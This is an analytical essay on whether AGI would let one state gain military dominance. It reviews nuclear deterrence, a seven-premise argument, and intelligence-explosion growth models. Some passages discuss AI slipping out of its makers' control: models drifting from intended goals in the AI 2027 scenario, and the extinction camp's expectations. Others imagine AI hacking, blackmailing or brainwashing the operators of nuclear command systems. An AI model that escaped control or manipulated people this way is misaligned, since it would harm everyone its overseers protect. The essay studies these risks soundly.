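# Would AGI Overturn the Balance of Military Power?

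## What does it mean to say AGI would change the balance of power?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some technologists and strategists claim that the first state to build it would gain a military and economic lead that no rival could match. Others expect armies and economies to absorb AGI slowly, as they did earlier technologies, or argue that nuclear weapons already limit what a state could achieve with any lead. The dispute matters even while unresolved, because a government that expects a rival to gain an unmatchable lead has a reason to act before that happens.

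### Power among states

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states, which limits what each can force on the others. No higher authority protects states, so each watches the strength of the others. When one grows much stronger, the others can arm themselves or ally against it, and scholars of international relations call both responses balancing. The claim that AGI would overturn the balance therefore means that one state would pull ahead and that balancing by the others would come too late or achieve too little.

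Strength in this sense is relative. Suppose two rivals have 100 warships each and both double their fleets. Both are stronger, but neither can force anything new on the other. If one goes from 100 to 120 while the other goes from 100 to 200, the first has a larger navy but a weaker position than before. Strength also depends on the particular rival, since a fleet that could blockade an island may be little use against a landlocked country. A steep rise in what AI systems can do increases absolute capability, but it shifts the balance only if one state has more of that capability than another or uses it better.

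For most of history, a state's military strength depended on its economy. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that a state's safety from invasion used to depend on the size of its forces relative to the attacker's. He adds that the size and quality of those forces depended on a large population and an advanced economy. Allies could make up for a shortage of either. Technology, often developed for purposes other than war, changed what a given force could do. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of the marine chronometer, which merchants wanted for navigation and which let European navies threaten coasts they previously could not.

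After a technology is invented, it still has to spread across firms, armed forces and countries. This process is called diffusion, and armed forces differ a great deal in how well they manage it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee that those who adopt a military technology well have historically benefited more than those who make the breakthrough (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). Fearon gives the example of AGI producing a brilliant design for a drone swarm. Someone would still have to build factories and production lines, and an army would then have to make thousands of further decisions to turn the drones into something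 it could fight with.

Nuclear weapons greatly weakened the connection between a state's wealth and its safety. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, for instance because some of its missiles are on submarines that the attacker cannot find. To escape retaliation, the attacker would need either a disarming first strike, which destroys the rival's ability to respond with nuclear weapons, or a near-perfect defence. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 percent of that of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and whose economy is tiny beside any of theirs. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear forces make it fairly secure against invasion, even though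 the United States has thousands more warheads, tanks and soldiers. Nuclear-armed rivals can still fight and coerce one another, but the side losing on the battlefield can raise the risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much as its strength.

### AGI and superintelligence

Neither "AGI" nor "balance of power" has a settled definition, and the definition an author chooses can decide part of the argument in advance. Karl Mueller, a defence analyst, reserves the word AGI for systems that can improve themselves and create new applications autonomously. Enthusiasts base their predictions of explosive growth and transformed armed forces on those abilities, so a reader who accepts that AGI in Mueller's sense is coming has already accepted much of their argument. Fearon uses the word for everything from present-day machine learning to superintelligence,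 because he wants his objections to apply to the whole range. That broad definition is reasonable in an argument about what no AI could do, but it would be misleading in one about what AI has already done, because results from existing systems would count as results about AGI.

AGI that only matched human ability could still upset world politics, because software can run in many copies. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Programmers that good already exist, but nobody has a million of them on demand. How many copies a state could run would depend on its compute, meaning the hardware and processing power for training and running AI. A lead in AGI could therefore be in quality, quantity, or both.

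Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a way to speed up all later military innovation, which is why the boldest predictions rest more on superintelligence than on AGI. Proponents usually connect AGI to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve their successors. Someone who accepts that AGI is near but doubts the explosion has no reason to accept predictions that depend on it. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if model performance keeps rising predictably with size, data and compute, but adds that other researchers are more sceptical.

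Fearon calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition. If an author may credit superintelligence with any power that physics permits, every defence fails by assumption. He prefers to ask what superintelligence could not do. For example, if a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, no machine can predict the choice, however intelligent it is, because it lacks the information.

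### Four versions of the claim

People who say that AGI would change the balance of power may be making any of four claims, which differ greatly in strength.

1. AI is a useful military technology. Forces that use it well fight better than they would without it.
2. AGI shifts the ranking of powers over decades. Countries that adopt it widely outgrow those that do not.
3. AGI gives subnuclear dominance. One state becomes overwhelmingly superior in every kind of force, except that rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
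4. AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage. The leader can dominate the world, nuclear-armed rivals included, because it can find, block or disable their means of retaliation.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is useful in war. The idea that it could slowly reorder the powers also has good historical support. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Mitre describes a similar "systemic shift", in which AGI shifts the advantage in long-standing military contests such as hiding against finding, or precision against mass. Such a change may eventually be enormous and still leave rivals years to copy, form alliances and adapt.

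The term "subnuclear dominance" comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, whose candidates for producing it include new generations of drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. These would be wonder weapons, new capabilities that suddenly give their first owner a decisive military edge. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase is borrowed from nuclear strategy and can mislead, because the strike would prevent the victim from retaliating with a cyberattack but would leave its missiles intact. A good part of the world has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, and for those countries subnuclear dominance would look much like total dominance.

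Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Hendrycks and colleagues call a similar condition a "strategic monopoly" and list what might bring it about: sensors that reveal submarines, systems that locate every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops whatever survives a first strike. Definitions differ on how long the advantage must last as well as how large it must be. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, define it as superiority sufficient for overwhelming military and economic dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to sustain the position indefinitely. A two-year lead might meet the first of these two definitions but not the second, unless the leader used that time to shut down everyone else's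 AI programmes by force, a course Amadori and colleagues consider. Any first-mover advantage, the benefit of having a technology before rivals do, varies in both size and duration, and a small one that lasts may be worth more than a large one that fades quickly.

Evidence for a weak version of the claim is not necessarily evidence for a stronger one. According to Segal, Anthropic's Claude model supported American military operations in Iran in early 2026. This is evidence that AI is a useful military technology, or at least that commanders thought so. It is little evidence that AI could change the ranking of powers, because the United States was already far stronger than Iran. It is no evidence of subnuclear dominance, which would have to hold against a capable rival with advanced AI of its own. It also provides no evidence about nuclear deterrence, including the submarine problem, because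 Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

It is easy to slip the strongest version in as a premise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff by means of game theory. For the standoff, let *V* be the value of winning, *π* the probability that a first strike succeeds, *D* the destruction if it fails, and *I* a cost that the attacker pays either way. Striking breaks even when *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, so the prize must be worth at least

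*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

With a 90 percent chance of success and destruction (*D*) of 1,000, and ignoring any fixed cost, the prize must exceed about 111. Doubling the destruction doubles that threshold to about 222, which is how deterrence works. In the model's AGI race, by contrast, the threshold for deploying AGI does not depend on *D*, because waiting makes a player no safer from catastrophe. The model also assumes that a state with AGI under its control dominates the other absolutely and faces no threat of a second strike. Racing looks hard to resist under these assumptions, but they include the strongest of the four claims, so the result cannot count as support for that claim.

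### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its rival is about to strike, and preventively when it expects the rival to be stronger later. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006) describes the pre-emptive attacker as wanting to strike first rather than second, and the preventive attacker as wanting to fight sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, and arguably the only clear-cut pre-emptive war in a century. Preventive wars are more common. The US and British governments called the 2003 invasion of Iraq pre-emptive, but Iraq was not about to attack, and the motive was fear of weapons it might have later. International law accepts genuine pre-emption as self-defence and usually forbids preventive attacks. Some cases are hard to classify. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor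 in 1981, the threat was years away, but the chance to remove it was about to pass.

An attack on a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching AGI would normally be called preventive, because the attacker would fear what the rival was going to become. Writers on AI do not always use the term this way. Pruet and colleagues, for example, describe a lagging state that strikes to avoid a worse future as making a "preemptive attack". Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. Under their system, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter rivals from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

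### Who disagrees, and why the answer matters even if the claim is false

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. The dominance camp expects the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower everyone else. It includes technologists such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Some AI company leaders come close to this view. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, and Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The pitch was written to raise money, so it is weak evidence for the prediction. The extinction camp agrees that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly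 powerful but expects its makers to lose control of it, in which case no state would hold the advantage. The replacement camp expects AI to take over much human work without enabling any one actor to overpower all the others.

International relations scholars and defence analysts tend to be more sceptical about the military side, but they don't all agree. Fearon thinks a decisive wonder weapon and an AGI-driven shift in global power are both too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or an attack. Mitre treats both as possibilities that the US government should plan for. None of the national security experts whom the OpenAI team interviewed claimed to be able to predict how AI would change international security.

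Governments will have to act without knowing who is right, and false beliefs about power have contributed to wars before. In 1914 German leaders thought that industrialisation would soon make Russia too strong to defeat. Mueller, Castillo and colleagues note that they overestimated Russia's growth, but the belief still helped push Europe into war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a similar danger that expectations of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage could drive an all-out AGI race, whether or not the advantage is real.

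It is uncertain how far such a belief would push a government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that it would lead to an attack. Cyberattacks might not work, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The paper also says that a state might take the risk anyway if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Mueller raises the possibility that Chinese leaders would be content to let American firms reach AGI first because they expect China to put it to better use. In that case, they would want spies in the American laboratories and would have little reason to bomb them.

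## How does the argument get from AGI to military dominance?

A government has reason to fear a rival's AI laboratories only if it expects AGI to turn quickly into military power. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces the reasoning behind that expectation to the statistician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether the front-runner in such an explosion would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

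Bostrom had in mind one AI project pulling ahead of all the others, and the project did not have to belong to a government. Mateusz, in a critique for the research group Convergence Analysis, credits two essays of 2024 with spreading the idea that states should race for such an advantage: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. People who make the argument usually leave some of its steps unstated. In full, it has seven premises:

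1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI then makes AI improve faster, so a small lead widens.
3. The leader turns its AI to weapons research and gets through decades of military progress in a few years.
4. It builds the new weapons in large numbers, and its forces learn to use them.
5. Those forces beat anything its rivals have, perhaps including nuclear weapons.
6. The advantage lasts long enough to use.
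7. The leader keeps control of its AI and is willing to exploit its position.

### From better AI to better weapons

Human researchers limit how fast AI can improve. As Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the argument, that limit disappears once AI systems can do the research themselves. Compute or energy might become the new limit, but AI could ease that too by designing faster chips and speeding up their production. The developer with the best AI would then also be improving its AI fastest. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI may be only one or two years from autonomously building its successor.

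How much this helps the leader depends on timing. *The Polarity Problem* compares how quickly the first powerful system gains strength with the delay before the next one appears. According to Pimpale, many people who thought about AGI in the early 2010s expected it to run on explicit programming and logic, without long training. Such a system might have gone from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, and its owner might have had nanotechnology before anyone else had a comparable machine. Large language models need long training, and Pimpale expects them to take months or years at best to make the same advance. Several projects could then be advancing at once, which makes a decisive lead less likely.

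A state that did get ahead in AI would use it to develop weapons. Amodei expects AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) takes this to mean machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields, which could produce weapons systems, among other things. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians working day and night to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. An army might go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and have nuclear missiles a couple of years after that. He argues that none of this requires godlike inventions, since the American-led coalition routed Iraq in 1991 with better sights, sensors and guided weapons, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years.

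Someone would still have to build the weapons, and proponents expect AI to help with that too. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will solve robotics and that robot factories will multiply, giving the leader in AI millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Hendrycks and colleagues argue more generally that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's economic strength may come to depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it on. Fearon thinks that, because it takes time to turn a design into a working force, AGI's most important military effect may be helping one country make its arms industry far more efficient than any other. But he expects this to depend more on the country's government and society than on AGI.

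### What a six-month lead is worth

The claim that a short lead could be decisive depends on a multiplication. Let *s* be the number of times faster that research runs with AGI, and let *L* be the leader's head start in years. During its head start, the leader makes

*G* = *s* × *L*

years of progress at the old rate. If research runs 10 times faster, a six-month lead equals 5 years of progress. The rival also moves forward by half a year in that time, so the gap between them is really 4.5 years, but this correction hardly matters when *s* is large.

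Aschenbrenner puts the gap in 1991 at 20 to 30 years. If research ran 10 times faster than before, opening a gap that large would take a lead of two to three years. With a lead of only six months, research would have to run 40 to 60 times faster.

Aschenbrenner's numbers only partly fit this. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, or somewhat more if it takes less than a decade. He says a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's was. At 10 times the old speed, a one-year lead gives a gap of only about 10 years, so the comparison holds only at the upper end of his range. He also thinks a lead of mere months could be enough, although three months at that speed is worth only two and a half years. He supports that claim differently, arguing that in a fast intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI that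 is far superior, and that the first superintelligences might shut down a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built many new weapons.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar calculation. He assumed that AI would bring change like that of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years would then be worth as much as the roughly 30-year leads that have let some states dominate others in the past. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to dominate at 30 percent or more. The reasoning fails if technology also leaks to rivals ten times faster, and Kokotajlo later added a note that the original argument "made a big mistake", so his estimate deserves little weight.

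The formula leaves out testing, production and training. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to reach the troops, with four spent on research and design and six on everything else. If AGI makes only research and design 10 times faster, the weapon arrives after 6.4 years. Overall progress is then about 1.6 times faster, and a six-month lead equals less than ten months of progress at the old pace. This assumes that each generation of weapons must go through every stage before work on the next begins. If designers could move through several generations without waiting for test results, the leader would keep the larger gap in design. But its troops would still wait six years for the benefit, and the rival could use that time to copy or steal the designs or prepare for the weapons.

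Aschenbrenner replies that robots would speed up the factories too. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, which would leave rivals far behind "within at most a decade". But a decade is much longer than the leads he calls decisive. An economy growing at 30 percent a year is only 1.7 times its original size after two years, though nearly 14 times after ten. A plan to overwhelm rivals through production therefore needs a long lead. Hacking could work with a shorter one, but the plan would then depend almost entirely on a single kind of attack.

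### The weapons

Most of the weapons that proponents name would be far more advanced versions of something that already exists. The table draws mainly on Aschenbrenner and on Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Weapon | What it extends | What proponents add |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Drones that Azerbaijan and Ukraine have used to good effect | Billions of autonomous drones, including mouse-sized ones that secretly find and sabotage nuclear forces |
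| Cyberattack | Hacking of military and industrial systems | A sudden strike that cripples a country's forces or infrastructure |
| Submarine and launcher detection | Present-day sensors and data analysis | The location of every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher |
| Missile defence | Interceptors like those that stopped most of an Iranian attack on Israel | Thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile |
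| New weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear and biological weapons | Thousandfold increases in destructive power, or pathogens that target one ethnic group |
| Unknown inventions | Nothing in particular | For example, a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely |

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention exotic devices that would disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a "fog of war machine" that would generate elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions and capabilities.

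Larger drone swarms and better interceptors are extensions of known technology. Engineers understand the principles, and the open questions are about cost, numbers and reliability. The remote deactivation of nuclear weapons is speculation, because nobody has described how it would work. Submarine detection is harder to classify. Navies already know how to find a single submarine, but an attacker who wanted to escape retaliation would have to find nearly all of them at the same time, and being able to find one is weak evidence of being able to do that.

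### Can anyone test the claim?

Fearon complains that debates about such weapons turn into "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. No evidence can count against a claim about AGI if its defenders answer every countermeasure by imagining a new ability. If AGI could hack into a country's nuclear command system, the country could cut the system off from outside networks, but then perhaps AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. A country facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle bombs in, as traffickers do with drugs, but then perhaps AGI could detect every smuggler.

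Fearon adds that if AGI did confer unlimited powers, the rational course would be to destroy all AI research at home and abroad rather than race to build AGI, because no country could trust its own leaders with such powers.

In a 2025 talk, Mitre said that a wonder weapon might be a tool that accurately predicts how complex scenarios turn out. The limit that Fearon illustrates with the coin-tossing general applies to this idea too. Whether the United States and China will fight a war in 2028 depends on countless interactions that no machine can observe, so Fearon does not believe that AGI could give a definite answer. It could offer a probability, but there is no set of similar wars to test such forecasts against, so a general would have trouble telling a good forecast from a misleading one.

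Some predictions do invite Fearon's complaint because they are too broad to evaluate easily. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human ability within about a decade and says it will cause an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought and war.

Pimpale replies to the general problem by narrowing the claim. An early superintelligence would probably reach the easier inventions first, and most of those are things people already expect within 20 to 50 years. A state seeking dominance would also have reason to use the first method that worked, since a rival might catch up while it waited for a better one. Critics can therefore list the likely methods and examine what materials each one needs, how long it takes and how a rival could counter it. Pimpale points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some 30 years before anyone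 built one.

The Wells example is weaker than it looks, because it is a successful prediction chosen without counting the imagined weapons that never arrived. The reply is still a good one for drones, cyberattacks and missile defence, which people can study now. It doesn't work for unknown inventions, which may be a reason for caution but cannot support a confident prediction that the leader would win.

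Pimpale also gives a test for whether a method would overcome nuclear deterrence. The method would have to do at least one of three things: leave the victim's leaders unable or unwilling to order retaliation, destroy the weapons they would retaliate with, or stop the retaliation from doing damage the attacker cares about.

### Keeping the lead and using it

How long the advantage must last depends on how the leading state plans to use it. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals would neutralise if they knew about them. A state can use a public capability as a threat for as long as its lead lasts, but it benefits from a covert one only if it attacks, so Pimpale expects covert capabilities to do more harm.

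The leader must also be willing to act. Pimpale treats this willingness as part of a decisive strategic advantage, whereas Bostrom treats it separately. A disease that killed 99 percent of humanity might serve a terrorist group but would be useless to a democracy. In the early Cold War, American hawks argued for attacking the Soviet Union while it could not yet retaliate in kind, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

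Mateusz doubts that even enormous superiority would let a state impose its values on others without doing unacceptable moral harm. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political results it wanted. At most a few hundred people live on North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal. They have Stone Age technology, yet they have driven off every attempt at contact. Mateusz admits the comparison is imperfect, partly because industrial countries have little to gain from the island.

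Proponents can answer that dominance does not require governing anyone. Pimpale considers the leader dominant if it can stop others from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. That is much easier than remaking a foreign society, though against a large country it might still take years of inspections, threats and air strikes.

None of this benefits the leader if it loses control of its own AI, as the extinction camp expects. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, AI speeds up its own development during a race between the United States and China, and successive models drift from the goals their makers intended. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says an American national project to win the race would have to stay ahead, avoid war, keep advanced AI away from terrorists, convert its lead into a decisive advantage, keep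 control of its systems and prevent a power grab at home. Barnett and Scher think this combination is too difficult to be worth the risk. Their institute expects loss of control by default, so a reader who is more hopeful about control may judge the project less harshly, but the project would still have to accomplish the other tasks.

### Which claim needs which premises

The weaker versions of the claim need much less than the whole argument.

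| Premise | Useful military technology | New ranking of powers over decades | Subnuclear dominance | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI automates AI research | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A small lead widens | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Weapons research speeds up greatly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The leader builds and fields the results | On a modest scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
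| 5. They beat existing forces | No | No | All but nuclear forces | All forces |
| 6. The lead lasts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7. The leader has control and is willing to exploit its position | Control only | Control only | Yes | Yes |

A state could dominate a much weaker country without an intelligence explosion, so automated research and a widening lead matter mainly between near equals such as the United States and China. If hacking alone could disable a rival's forces, the leading state would not need mass production, even to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

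The number of premises is a reason for caution. If each of the seven has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all seven are true is 48 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 21 percent. Other routes to dominance raise the overall chance of dominance somewhat, but each needs its own evidence.

Aschenbrenner endorses nearly the whole argument, including the claim that nuclear forces could be defeated. But he hopes the United States would use its advantage to bargain with China. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for limits on the technology's spread.

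Amodei's aim in his 2024 essay is more modest. As Mateusz describes it, a coalition of democracies would seek "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. Amodei wanted the democracies to be strong enough that autocracies could not undermine, conquer or sabotage them. The democracies could achieve this while their rivals kept their nuclear weapons, so his aim does not depend on a disarming strike.

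Hendrycks and colleagues are as bold as Aschenbrenner about what might happen. They compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they present this advantage as a possibility, and they expect rivals to consider sabotage before any state gains it.

Mitre, whose testimony draws on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, distinguishes wonder weapons from systemic shifts, which other writers tend to combine. He says that a wonder weapon could upset the military balance "in key theaters", which is far short of world domination. Countries can prepare for a wonder weapon by watching for sudden breakthroughs, but preparing for a systemic shift means reforming their own armed forces, which would be worth doing even if no intelligence explosion ever came. Richard Danzig makes a similar argument in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI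 and Cyber*, a July 2025 interview. He treats reliance on a future "messianic" AGI as a strategic error when present-day AI is already producing breakthroughs in particular areas.

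## Could a short lead in AI grow into a long one?

The argument for military dominance needs a small lead in AI to widen. Whether it does depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Economists often describe this feedback with a single equation. If *A* is the capability of a developer's best system, then

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᶠ.

Capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power *f*. The constant *k* sets the pace, and *f* measures the strength of the feedback. At *f* = 0, capability rises by the same amount every year, however good the AI already is. At *f* = 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, which gives steady percentage growth. When *f* is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

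Suppose two developers follow the same path, and the follower reaches each level six months after the leader. The leader starts at *A* = 1, and *k* is 1 per year. The table shows how many times more capable the leader is than the follower.

| *f* | Leader's capability after *t* years | Ratio after 6 months | Ratio later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 1.56 | 1.19 after 4 years, 1.09 after 10 years |
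| 1 | *e*ᵗ | 1.65 | 1.65 at all times |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 2 | 3 after 9 months, 11 after 0.95 years |

The follower is always exactly six months behind, but the amount of progress made in six months changes. With *f* = 2, the equation reaches infinity after one year, so in practice something it leaves out would stop the growth before then.

A lead can also become much larger without *f* exceeding 1. If AI gave all research a one-time, permanent tenfold speedup, *k* would rise from 1 to 10. If *f* = 1 and the follower got the same speedup six months later, the ratio would rise from 1.65 to about 148 and stay there.

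Whether a lead is widening also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. If two developers' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, but the ratio of their logarithms shrinks towards 1.

### How strong is the feedback?

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, simulates what happens after an AI company automates all its research. The company can replace each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Its stock of chips stays constant, so all further progress comes from better software.

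The result depends heavily on a quantity Davidson and Houlden call *r*, roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the amount of thinking that goes into research doubles. AI does this thinking, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of thinking the same chips can do. Each doubling therefore comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, which is the same condition as *f* > 1. Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimate a 60 percent chance that progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while.

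Davidson and Houlden also estimate a 60 percent chance that the company would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance of more than ten. A six-month lead would be worth about 18 months of progress at the old pace if AI advanced three times as fast, and five years if it advanced ten times as fast. Both are well short of the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, and they measure progress in AI rather than in weapons. Davidson and Houlden think a thirtyfold speed-up over a whole year would require a major change in how AI works. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

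The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. One reason for doubt, according to *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug and agricultural research have both seen rapidly diminishing returns, and even a slow decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement.

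Even with diminishing returns, progress slows only if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the research effort, which would grow with the number of AI researchers, and *r* already compares the two. Thorstad's other objection, that a single bottleneck could halt the process, is harder to answer. Slow experiments could hold up research however fast AI could think, much as slow testing and production could hold up new weapons. Anthropic has already met a version of this problem. Its AI now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

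The most important bottleneck may be compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If AI researchers could make up for scarce compute by choosing their experiments more cleverly, a fixed stock of chips would matter less. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily thinking can replace compute. They found that thinking is a good substitute in their main model, but almost no substitute in a model that assumes useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. In that second model, an intelligence explosion would need more chips.

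Davidson and Houlden assume something in between, and their forecast would be much too high if the alternative model is right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence on compute as mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Newer theory has not resolved the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves bottlenecks in training and experiments to later research. If compute turns out to be the limit, a lead in chips would matter more than a lead in algorithms.

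### How long a large lead would last

Each round of improvement also takes time, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that if it cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however much each round adds. With such a minimum, growth at *f* = 2 would still be faster than exponential, so the leader would continue to pull away.

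Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. It would accelerate as AI shortened the time between generations of AI systems, then settle into a much faster exponential once that time reached its minimum. It would level off at some limit, such as the best that current chips or methods can do.

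On this view, the leader's advantage would grow enormously and then shrink. Davidson and Houlden note that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a leader six months ahead has 3.2 times the follower's effective compute. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would give it 100,000 times as much. But Davidson and Houlden guess that fully automated research could improve software by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching fundamental limits. At the faster pace, the leader would reach those limits in 7 to 19 months, and the follower six months later. Progress would probably slow near the limits, which would lengthen these times. Still, the leader might have only a year or two to use its advantage, unless it stopped the follower or the follower got stuck at a lower limit.

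Ord nevertheless warns that self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. A lead of a year or two would be more useful for a plan based on hacking than for one based on mass production.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, offer the most direct test of whether the feedback is already strong enough. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their model, it would if

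return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from algorithms > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and this puts the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

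Claude Opus 4.8 is also 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. If both are right, each point added about 9 percent to productivity. That is below the threshold, which would have required about a ninefold gain over the 16 points.

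The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year. With that figure in place of their own, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but the estimate is too rough to show how far away that point is.

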